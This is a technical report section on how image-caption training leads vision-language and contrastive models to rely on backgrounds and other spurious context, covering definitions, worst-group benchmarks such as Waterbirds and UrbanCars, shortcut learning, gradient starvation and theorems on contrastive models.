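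Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) state in *Going Denser with Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* that COCO captions mention parts much less often than objects, but they support this with an example, not a count. They also tested four object detectors, systems that find and name things in a picture. In detecting dogs' legs, three of the four scored 0.1% or less in average precision and the fourth scored 3.1%. A detector trained on labelled parts scored 14.8%. Sun and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to a shortage of parts in the training data and partly to the detectors' tendency to propose regions the size of whole objects.

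The claim that web captions mention scenes more than parts is therefore an inference, based on one good count of body parts in research captions, some indirect evidence and a plausible explanation of why people write this way. Alt-text could differ. For example, a shop selling handbags may well mention the strap and the zip because customers want to know about them.

### Captions written by machines

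Developers increasingly use models to write captions, but a model trained on human text can learn to omit what people omit. *Communication breakdown* (2022) found that neural networks used fewer adjectives and fewer rare words in captions than people did. Feinglass and Yang found that ConZIC, an automatic captioner, rarely produced the words that introduce parts.

GPT-4 wrote a large share of LLaVA-1.5's training data. The instructions it received asked for counts and relative positions, and number words appeared in 12.4% of the texts. After checking by hand, Kamath and colleagues lowered the estimate for real counting to 6.0%. Many of the texts they rejected gave a wrong number or a wrong position, such as "left of" for something on the right. Negation and time, which the instructions didn't request, remained rare. For the original LLaVA, GPT-4 didn't receive the images, so it had little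 chance of restoring what people had left out of their captions.

All of these captioners date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but the results suggest that they too will need to be asked explicitly for details that people usually leave out.

### How a gap makes room for a false link

Omission and spurious association are different problems, and either can occur without the other. If captions never mention how many legs an animal has, a model gets little practice in representing that number. A model that treats snow as evidence for "polar bear" has learned a false association, which biases its errors in a predictable direction. Captions that listed every part of a polar bear would still accompany pictures of snow, so the model could still learn this association. Leaving legs out of the captions wouldn't tie polar bears to snow if the bears appeared equally often on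 every kind of ground.

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) made pictures of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other properties, and trained five contrastive models on them. For each model, they chose one property that every caption named, and each caption also named one other property picked at random. Each model's vectors depended most on the property that its captions always named.

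Schrodi and colleagues counted more attribute words than object words in LAION-2B, yet most existing contrastive models respond more strongly to objects. They argue that a word's overall frequency matters less than how likely people are to mention the thing when it is in the picture. People usually name the main object but only a few of its many attributes. Legs probably score low on this measure, because they are visible in most pictures of horses but few captions mention them.

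A model can still learn to use parts of an object that captions omit. To match "horse" and "cow" to the right pictures, it has to use some visible difference, which may well be the shape of the head. But captions that omit the parts don't directly train it to represent each one separately.

Models can fill in details that captions leave out by relying on correlated properties or memorised text. Cai and colleagues trained contrastive models on computer-generated images in which an object's colour depended on its horizontal position. When the captions named only the object's shape, only shape was predictable from the image vectors. When the captions also named its position, colour became partly predictable, although no caption mentioned it, because knowing the position allowed a fair guess at the colour. The guess would presumably fail on images where the two don't go together. According to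 *PARTONOMY* (2025), models that take both images and text are poor at identifying parts, and occasionally list parts they memorised from text.

Counting alone can produce the false link. *CAPTOR* (2026) groups image patches that look alike and counts which caption words accompany each group. When an object almost always appears in one setting, the method links the object to the words for that setting, which lowers its score on a benchmark of everyday objects. A neural network can do more than count, but it learns from the same pairings of images and captions.

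Leaving properties out of captions can also help a model. Cai and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the contrastive loss, that the best possible encoders depend only on properties that the captions report faithfully. Omitted properties are lost, except where they can be guessed from the reported ones. In their simulations, models were more reliable after a property changed if the captions had omitted it. By this reasoning, captions that never mentioned surroundings would help a model to ignore them. The Flickr captions do nearly the opposite, often naming the scene and seldom the parts. If web captions are similar, training rewards a model much more for representing snow, grass and water than for representing legs.

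## Spurious association: when a learned correlation counts as a mistake

A model that represents snow better than legs hasn't necessarily learned anything false. Polar bears live among snow and ice, and a person who sees a pale, distant animal on an ice floe will guess "polar bear" for much the same reason. Calling the link between snow and polar bears a mistake requires a standard for which features the model should use, or for the settings in which it should be accurate.

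A core feature is a property that makes a thing belong to its class, such as the shape or parts of an animal. A context feature is a property of the surroundings, such as the background or an accompanying object. The same feature can be either, depending on the question being asked. If a man holds an umbrella on a sunny day, the umbrella is a core feature when the question is what he is holding, but a context feature when the question is what the weather is like.

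### Two definitions

The definition used so far is statistical. Under it, an association is spurious if it held in training but fails in cases the model is meant to handle. Under the causal definition, an association is spurious if the feature doesn't make the answer true. A polar bear that walks from snow onto grass is still a polar bear, so by this definition snow is spurious however often polar bears and snow appear together.

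In statistics, a spurious correlation is traditionally one that arises by coincidence or from a common cause, rather than because one variable causes the other. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that 44% judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data, 36% by whether it is relevant to the task, and only 4% by whether it is causal. (A paper could count in more than one category.) Some definitions combine causality with how the model is trained. Sarridis and colleagues, for example, call an attribute spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but has no causal relation to it.

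The two definitions often agree. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) imagines restaurant reviewers who like pizza, so the word "pizza" tends to accompany praise. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, which makes "pizza" spurious in the causal sense. The correlation would also reverse among reviewers who dislike pizza.

The causal and statistical definitions can give different results. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range and the peak brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Making the night brighter wouldn't change the tides, so the correlation is spurious by the causal definition. But it is stable, and a model could use it to predict tides fairly well, so it isn't spurious by the statistical definition.

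In the opposite case, a word has a causal effect on the label but does not predict it reliably. Removing "not" from "the pizza was not good" reverses the verdict, but a model that learned to treat "not" as a sign of a bad review would fail on a website where people often write "not bad at all". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) therefore separates irrelevant features, such as a film director's name, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as "not". A model should ignore the director's name but use "not" together with the words around it.

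The statistical definition suits this report better because it concerns errors that users will encounter. Its weakness is that someone has to specify the cases the model is meant to handle. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely do this, and no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

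The strength of a correlation in training also doesn't determine whether it is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a 2024 survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that doesn't predict the label and occurs with several classes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect. If every polar bear in a corpus stood on snow and no other animal did, snow would predict the label perfectly in training, and the model would have no counterexample to learn from.

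### When using the snow is rational

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of polar bear and brown bear photographs. The polar bears are on snow in 95% of their photographs and the brown bears in 10%. In one picture the animal's shape favours "polar" by 4 to 1, so shape alone gives a probability of 80%. If shape and ground are independent pieces of evidence for each species, their odds multiply. On snow, this gives

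$$\frac{P(\text{polar})}{P(\text{brown})} = \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{0.95}{0.10} = 38,$$

or a probability of about 97%. Off snow, the odds are 4 × 0.05/0.90, or 0.22, and the probability is about 18%. The animal has the same shape in both pictures, but the ground changes the answer. Off snow, the shape would have to favour "polar" by more than 18 to 1 before "polar" became the better guess.

These probabilities are correct as long as new photographs come from the same source. About 82% of the bears with this shape that aren't on snow will be brown. Suppose that every bear's shape favors one species over the other by 4 to 1, so that a model using only shape is right 80% of the time. The best rule that uses both shape and ground always picks the species that the ground favors, because the ground is always the stronger evidence. This rule is right 92.5% of the time.

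Now suppose someone uses the model in a zoo where all the bears live on grass, half of them polar and half brown. The rule based on the ground labels every bear brown and is right half the time, while the rule based on shape is still right 80% of the time. The model hasn't changed, but using the ground is no longer rational because the correlation has shifted.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) states a condition under which such reliance must increase the error. If, in use, the context adds no information about the answer beyond what the core features give, then

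$$E[(h-y)^2] = E[(\bar h-y)^2] + E[(h-\bar h)^2].$$

Here *h* is the model's prediction, *y* is the right answer, and $\bar h$ is the prediction averaged over contexts with the core features held fixed. The last term measures how much the prediction changes with the context, and it is positive whenever the context makes any difference.

In a wildlife park where half the bears of each species are on snow, some bears have a shape that favours "polar" by 4 to 1. For these bears, the model gives "polar" a probability of 97% on snow and 18% elsewhere, with an average squared error of 0.37. Averaging the two predictions would reduce the error to 0.21. This calculation holds only if the background is completely uninformative. If snow is still slightly informative about the species, ignoring it can reduce accuracy.

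### Hard cases

Suppose the bear is too blurred to identify by its shape. If it is standing on snow, the ground alone makes "polar" 90% likely, and the model has no better evidence. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, note that when core features are noisy, even the best possible model needs the spurious feature to reach its highest accuracy. They also prove, for a simple linear model with fewer training examples than features, that removing a spurious feature can increase the error even when the core features determine the answer exactly.

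Guessing from context is therefore not a mistake in itself. It becomes one when the model will have to label blurred bears in places where the ground doesn't help identify them, or when the user wanted to know what the picture shows and would have preferred "a bear, too blurred to name".

Habitat is a harder case, because where an animal lives can be part of what it is. The word "waterbird" describes how a bird lives, and ducks have webbed feet because they swim. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* accepts that the correlation between waterbirds and water exists in the world and isn't a sampling accident. The survey still calls it spurious if the task is to classify birds by appearance, but says that if the task were to classify them by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be the spurious feature.

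A photo's background shows where one bird was at one moment, which may not be its species' usual habitat. A duck on a lawn, for example, is still a waterbird. The background can therefore mislead a model even when the task is to predict habitat, though it is usually better evidence of habitat than of the bird's name.

The association between butterflies and flowers is a clearer case, because flowers are not part of a butterfly. *RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns from pictures in which butterflies usually appear with flowers. Such a model will tend to fail on butterflies without flowers and on other animals with flowers. Joshi and colleagues' terms fit both failures. Flowers are not necessary for a butterfly, because removing them leaves the butterfly, and they are not sufficient, because adding them to a picture of a beetle doesn't produce a butterfly.

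Joshi and colleagues measure a feature's spuriousness as one minus the probability that adding it would make the label true. They admit that this may be too strict. By that measure, even a butterfly's wings are partly spurious, because birds have wings too. *Spawrious* (2023), a set of test images, uses a more practical criterion. Because people also use context, it counts a spurious feature as harmful only if the feature can trigger the answer when the object is absent.

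### Relevant but unreliable

These definitions assume a fixed set of labels and a known training set, but a generative vision-language model that answers any question about any picture has neither. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard and looks for errors in which a model relies too much on a dominant correlation that is "not necessarily irrelevant but is not generally reliable".

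A spurious association can involve a relevant feature. An umbrella in a picture is evidence of rain, so a model that ignored umbrellas would be worse at judging the weather. The model makes a mistake if it answers "rainy" when the picture also shows sunshine, because it gives the umbrella more weight than better evidence. The bear model makes a similar mistake when it gives the ground more weight than the bear's shape.

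The wording is less helpful for deciding individual cases, because almost every cue fails sometimes and "generally" doesn't specify how often is too often. To decide, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it for each suspected error, using the same question and correct answer. They kept the case if at least one of three models had accuracy at least 30 percentage points lower with the feature present.

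Each set has ten images, so 30 points is a difference of three images. A model with an even chance of being right on each image would show a drop at least this large by luck about 13% of the time, and having three models to try gave more chances of finding one. Human reviewers had already judged that the feature caused the original error, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the collection as a whole, but it could still account for some of the 124 cases.

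### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The usual way to look for reliance on context is to divide the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and context. Two kinds of bear and two kinds of ground make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of test images in group *g*, and the sum counts the images where the model's answer *f(x)* matches the label *y*. In the bear example, the rule that classifies bears by the ground scores 100% on polar bears on snow and on brown bears off snow, and 0% on the other two groups. Its overall accuracy is 92.5% and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

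Three datasets appear in much of this research. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes and the sea. They also adapted CelebA, an existing set of celebrity faces, by using hair colour as the label and gender as the misleading feature. Gender plays the same role as the background in Waterbirds, because it doesn't cause blond hair. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, made UrbanCars by pasting a car and a second object, such as a fireplug or a cow, onto a street or country scene.

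| | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Waterbird or landbird | Blond or dark hair | Urban or country car |
| Misleading feature | Background | Gender | Background and second object |
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 | 8,000 |
| Groups | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Rarest combination in training | 56 waterbirds on land | 1,387 blond men | 10 cars of each type with both features atypical |

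In Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds of each class have the matching background. In UrbanCars, each of the two misleading features matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the other, so both fail to match in only 0.25% of training images. In both test sets, each class appears equally often in every context.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy, weighted to match the mix of groups in training, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

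Worst-group accuracy is less informative when a dataset has two misleading features. In UrbanCars, these are the background and a second object, and the worst group is usually one where both are atypical. Accuracy on that group doesn't show which feature the model used. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how far accuracy drops when only the background is atypical, when only the second object is, and when both are.

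### Why a drop in accuracy is not enough

A low score on a group can have causes other than context. The classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds got every training image right, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It may have memorised many of these, and so few examples give it little from which to learn what waterbirds on land have in common. The Waterbirds training set also has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so a model that leaned towards the more common class would do badly on waterbirds against any background. According to its supplement, UrbanCars avoids this imbalance by using 4,000 training images of each type of car.

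Groups can also differ in difficulty. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) notes that one group may have more wrong labels than another. CLIP identified polar bears less reliably on grass than on snow, but the bears on grass may have been smaller in the picture, dirtier or partly hidden. Comparing the two groups can't separate these differences from the effect of the snow.

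Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tested how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on images from rare groups, which discourages it from using the correlation. If the correlation is the main problem, the reweighted model should predict the worst group's labels better. It did on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it did worse on NICO++, a benchmark of objects in varied settings. The best of 22 training methods reached a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8% on NICO++, so a very low worst-group score can occur where spurious correlation isn't the main difficulty.

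New test examples may add difficulties of their own. Joshi and colleagues tested a language model on pairs of sentences that share most of their words although one doesn't follow from the other. The model was right on 93.6% of such pairs from its usual benchmark and 56.2% of those from a specially written test, which also contained grammar that was rare in the model's training data. The paired sentences shared most of their words in both tests, so that overlap can't explain the difference.

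The pattern across groups is better evidence of a spurious association than the lowest score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes two-class models whose accuracy averages about 50% across four groups and is almost zero on the worst. This means the models are nearly always right where the context matches the class and nearly always wrong where it doesn't, like the bear rule that follows the ground. A general preference for one class couldn't explain errors on both classes.

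### Changing one feature at a time

Paired images test reliance more directly, because the object is the same in both. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, do this with Waterbirds and UrbanCars by keeping the bird or car fixed and changing only the background or the second object. They measure the model's reliance as

$$\Delta = z_c(x) - z_c(x'),$$

where *x* is the original image, *x'* is the changed one, and $z_c$ is the model's score for the class *c* that it chose for the original. This can reveal reliance even when the answer stays the same. A bear model whose probability of "polar" fell from 97% to 60% would still answer "polar", and its accuracy wouldn't register the change.

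*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test, which changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should alter the answer, such as replacing the bird and keeping the water. The two tests work best together, because a model that ignored the picture would pass the invariance test.

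Changing an input to test for a spurious association can introduce other differences that affect the result. *ExMap* (2024) tests models on Waterbirds images with the background removed. A bird on a blank background is unlike anything in the training set, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect that unfamiliarity. Wang and Lu exclude pairs in which the editing leaves conspicuous traces or alters other content. The SpuriVerse images are less closely matched because an image generator produced each one from a written description, so two scenes that differ in the umbrella may also differ in many other ways.

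## Shortcut learning: why training favours context over the object

A model that labels every bear on snow "polar" and every other bear "brown" is following a shortcut, a rule that relies on a spurious association. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions.

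Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned the position rule. It did well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance when position no longer matched shape. The training images contained no information showing that people would classify by shape.

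Shortcut learning differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training images but badly on new images from the same source, so a test on held-out images exposes the problem. A model that relies on a shortcut passes that test because the held-out images contain the same correlation. More images from the same source usually reduce overfitting, but they leave the shortcut as accurate as before.

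*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses a broader definition of a shortcut. It proves that if a task has a core feature, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut feature related to that core feature. Almost every real model has a shortcut under this definition, so finding one is little evidence that the model relies on backgrounds.

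### The argument

Why would training produce a rule based on the snow when the bear is in the picture too? The usual explanation has four steps:

1. The context often predicts the caption.
2. A model can therefore lower its loss by using the context alone.
3. Training favours features that are easy to extract, and backgrounds are easier to extract than the shapes of animals.
4. Once the loss is low, little remains to push the model towards the harder features.

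All four are plausible, but each holds only under certain conditions, and contrastive training on web data doesn't always meet them.

### Matching captions by background

Suppose a training batch contains four image-text pairs: a polar bear on snow, a camel on sand, a duck on water and a cow on grass. Each caption names only the animal. The image encoder encodes only the background, and the text encoder gives each animal's name a vector close to that of its usual background. Each image might then have a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other three. At a temperature of 0.01, every correct match gets a probability above 0.999999, so the loss is close to zero even though the model has used no information about the animals in the images.

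If a brown bear on snow replaces the cow, the encoder gives both bear images the same vector, so each caption is equally similar to both. At best, the model gives each of the two bear captions a probability of one half for these images. Each image then contributes a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and the average over the batch cannot fall below 0.35. The loss can go lower only if the encoder registers some difference between the bears. Fur colour would be enough, so the encoder need not learn their shape.

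CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs are more like the second batch than the first. If 2% of the images show snow, about 655 of them do. A model that detects only snow, in both images and captions, can narrow the candidates for each of these images from 32,768 captions to about 655. Learning this context lowers the loss for those images from 10.4 to 6.5, but most of the loss remains. To reduce it further, the model must distinguish polar bears from skiers and snowed-in cars, which requires at least some information about the animal.

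A model such as CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions within a batch, will seldom have to tell a polar bear from a brown bear on snow. If one pair in a million showed a brown bear on snow, only about 3% of batches of 32,768 pairs would contain one. *SuperCLIP* (2025) similarly notes that rare combinations of words in captions are unlikely to appear together in a batch unless the batch is extremely large. The model could therefore learn that a large animal on snow is a polar bear, and training would rarely penalise it.

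### Simple features and available features

Researchers had proposed that large networks do well on new data because training favours simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that this tendency, called simplicity bias, can also make a network ignore useful information altogether. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone.

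In their main image experiment, they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these composites. To find out which half the networks used, they shuffled one half at a time among the test images, so that it no longer indicated the class. Shuffling the photographs had no noticeable effect on the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

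The digits were slightly more reliable than the photographs, so a network could have favoured them for that reason. Shah and colleagues ruled this out with artificial data in which the simple feature was the less reliable one. That feature alone allowed 95% accuracy, while each of several more complex features allowed 100%. The networks relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

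Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features are simple, but a snowy background may not be simple in this sense. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing the hypothesis in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Because a statistically optimal classifier also uses the less reliable feature to some extent, they compare each network with that classifier and count only the additional reliance as shortcut bias.

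In one test, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the class. When each colour was right 90% of the time, the network relied more on whichever shape was larger. If the size difference was large enough, the network still relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less reliable. This matters for photographs of animals because the background usually covers more of the picture than the animal does.

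Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Accuracy on these birds rose when the researchers made the bird larger, blanked out patches of the background or removed the background's colour. The background's size and colour therefore seem to help make it easy for networks to use. These networks were trained on class labels, so the experiment doesn't show that contrastive models respond the same way.

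*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so predictivity and availability aren't entirely separate. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar argue that the preference for simple features depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression, in which a learner must describe its rule once and also encode the information that the rule fails to predict.

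In an invented example, a rule based on a bear's shape is always right but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule based on the ground. If the ground is misleading in 5% of photographs, correcting the ground rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per photograph. After about 35,000 photographs, the shape rule gives the shorter total description, counting both the rule and its corrections. If the ground is misleading in only 1%, this takes about 124,000 photographs. If it is never misleading, the ground rule's description always stays shorter.

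On a partly artificial benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that the features networks used changed in the same way as those of an ideal compressor. Their theory also predicts that more data can do harm when it makes a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

### When the loss stops teaching

With the usual classification loss, the push from a training example is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The push is therefore 500 times weaker at a probability of 0.999 than at 0.5. If the model has already learned the easy feature, snow, and the snow alone brings the probability up to 0.999, the example contributes very little to learning the bear's shape.

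In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) studied this effect, which is named after the gradient, the quantity that determines how training adjusts a network. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly so that a vertical line could just separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal position, although the boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, several common forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

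They also prove a version of this. If $z_2^*$ is the network's response to the weaker of two features at the end of training and $s_1$ is the strength of the other, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0.$$

Strengthening the dominant feature therefore makes the network respond less to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two features that occur together in some examples, and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is the right one, because it keeps the network from fitting noise.

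Contrastive training uses a loss of the same form, with the other captions in the batch as the wrong answers. In the first batch of four pairs, starvation would be almost complete. In a batch of 32,768, each snowy image is still compared with the captions of other snowy images, so the loss still pushes the model strongly to tell bears from skiers. Starvation instead affects the distinction between polar bears and other large animals on snow, because those other animals rarely appear in the batch.

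### A theorem about contrastive models

Besides testing CLIP on polar bears, Wang and colleagues prove that a simplified contrastive model can learn to rely on backgrounds. In their model, two hidden numbers generate each image-text pair. The first, the invariant feature, describes the animal. Its average is +1 for one class (say, polar bears) and −1 for the other (brown bears), with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{inv}}$. The second, the spurious feature, describes the background. Its average is $+\mu_{\text{spu}}$ on snow and $-\mu_{\text{spu}}$ on grass, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$. In training, the background matches the animal with probability $p$.

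The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Both encoders are linear, and training minimises a linearised version of the contrastive loss.
- The images and texts have at least about as many dimensions as there are training pairs.
- The correlation $p$ is close to 1, and the animals vary more than the backgrounds do ($\sigma_{\text{inv}} > \sigma_{\text{spu}}$).
- The background is prominent: $\mu_{\text{spu}} \ge (\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+2)/2 \ge 1$.

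With high probability, the model's zero-shot error on images with a misleading background is then at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)$, and its accuracy on images with a matching background is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_2)$. Both bounds are exact up to a term that vanishes as the number of pairs grows. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and

$$\kappa_1=\frac{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+2-2\mu_{\text{spu}}p}{R},\qquad \kappa_2=\frac{-2\mu_{\text{spu}}p-\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2}{R},$$

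$$R=\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2)^2\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+(2\mu_{\text{spu}}p-1)^2\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

If $\sigma_{\text{inv}}=1$, $\mu_{\text{spu}}=2$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}=0.5$ and $p$ is close to 1, the prominence condition holds, since 2 is more than 1.5. The denominator is $\sqrt{4+9\times 0.25}=2.5$, so $\kappa_1=(1+2-4)/2.5=-0.4$ and $\kappa_2=(-4-1)/2.5=-2$. The model mislabels at least about 66% of the bears on the wrong background and correctly labels at least about 98% of the bears on the usual background.

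Minimising the training loss produces a similarity score that is approximately a weighted sum of products, each multiplying one image feature by one text feature. Each product is weighted by how much its two features vary together in the training pairs. Images with snow tend to be paired with texts that mention polar bears, so snow in an image raises its score for "polar bear" even when the text doesn't mention snow.

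The proof mistakenly gives the link between background and animal a weight of $2\mu_{\text{spu}}p-1$. The definitions imply $\mu_{\text{spu}}(2p-1)$, which is the same only when $\mu_{\text{spu}}=1$. The proof also gives misleading backgrounds an average of −1 instead of $-\mu_{\text{spu}}$. Redoing the example from the definitions gives an error rate of about 81% where the background misleads and an accuracy above 99% where it matches. The conclusion still holds, and the effect is stronger than the published formula implies.

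The model's simplifications matter more. A linear encoder only computes weighted sums, and in this model the animal and the background are each a single number that a weighted sum can recover, so neither is harder to extract. Hermann and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions of their own, that linear networks have no bias towards more available features, whereas networks with a standard nonlinearity do. The linearised loss also drops the exponentials of the real one, so a wrong caption counts the same whether it almost matched the image or was far from matching. As a result, a second bear on snow has no special effect, and each pair's influence on training doesn't fade as the model becomes confident of the match.

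The theorem therefore leaves out the preference for easy features, gradient starvation, and the corrective effect of similar images in the same batch. It shows that a strong correlation and a prominent background can mislead a contrastive model even without gradient starvation or a preference for easy features. It can't show how much similar images in the same batch would help.

### A test with coloured backgrounds

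To check the theorem on real networks, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine kinds of object on plain coloured backgrounds. In the training images, each kind appeared on its own background colour 80% of the time. In the shifted test images, each object appeared on colours associated with the other kinds. The researchers trained two of OpenAI's CLIP models further on this dataset using the contrastive loss, in some runs with captions that named only the object and in others with captions that also named the background colour. For comparison, they trained the same image encoders as ordinary classifiers.

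| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, usual colours | ResNet-50, shifted colours | ViT-B/16, usual colours | ViT-B/16, shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 69.7 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Contrastive, object named | 95.7 | 0.8 | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| Contrastive, object and colour named | 94.1 | 0.2 | 97.1 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | 94.4 | 5.3 | 94.8 | 1.3 |

On the shifted images, most of the trained models scored below the 11% expected from guessing, evidently because they predicted the class from the colour. The contrastive loss did not consistently help, although one of the four contrastive runs did clearly better than the corresponding classifier.

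Before the extra training, the colours had almost no effect on either model, and a correlation of 80% was enough to change this. But ColoredCOCO tests further training on a small, artificial dataset with nine classes. Its batches contain a much narrower variety of competing captions than CLIP's original training did, and a plain colour is about as easy to learn as a feature can be.

Poor language understanding might also explain the failure, since the text encoder has to interpret the captions. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with coloured digits, replacing each caption with a perfect code for the digit and the colour. With two classes, and with digit and colour each matching the label 90% of the time, both methods scored 50.1% when the colours were reversed. However, the perfect codes reduced the contrastive objective to two ordinary classification tasks, one for the digit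 and one for the colour, so similar results are less surprising than they would be for full contrastive training.

### Whether detailed captions help

One reply is that captions carry more information than class labels, and that a model has to use more of the picture to match them. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP-style training with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text and learns to match two altered copies of the same image. They froze the encoders, trained a simple classifier on top for each of 12 other tasks, and averaged the scores.

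Trained on 100,000 Flickr images with their original titles, the CLIP-style model averaged 34.7%, compared with 55.5% for SimCLR. When the researchers replaced the titles with descriptions written by a captioning model, the average rose to 54.8%. It reached 58.8% when each image had five such descriptions and training used one at a time. They estimate that one pair with a descriptive caption from COCO is as useful for training as about five pairs from Flickr.

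In a test with artificial captions, a model did best when every caption listed all the objects and always used the same word for each. Captions that used random synonyms and left objects out lowered the average from 59.2% to 56.6%, but drawing from five captions per image made up for the loss. So describing the same image in several ways seems to help, while inconsistency from one image to the next makes learning harder. *SuperCLIP* also reports that models trained entirely on richer, rewritten captions did worse than models trained on the original ones.

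These results concern how useful the image vectors are for new tasks, and a model could improve on that measure while still relying on snow. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) addresses spurious features directly and describes two ways that contrastive training with detailed captions can reduce reliance on them.

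The first depends on variation within a class. Cows differ a great deal from one another, while grass looks much the same everywhere, so grass is the more dependable cue and an ordinary classifier uses it. A contrastive model also has to match each cow to its own caption, which requires information about the cows if the captions describe how they differ. The second depends on other classes. Suppose every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but a picture of a wolf has a bare tree in the background and its caption mentions the tree. A contrastive model can learn from the wolf picture that trees don't need leaves, but an ordinary classifier can't because it receives only the label "wolf".

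Xue and colleagues prove their results for almost the same linear model as Wang and colleagues but reach the opposite conclusion. The main difference is how prominent the background is. Xue and colleagues set the average of the spurious feature to 1, the same as the animal's. Putting $\mu_{\text{spu}}=1$ into the formula for $\kappa_1$, with the other values as before, gives an error of about 31% on misleading backgrounds instead of 66%. (The slip in the proof makes no difference at this value.) Contrastive training can therefore be fairly robust when the object is as prominent as its surroundings, but can fail when the surroundings dominate. Nobody seems to have measured which case is more common in web photographs.

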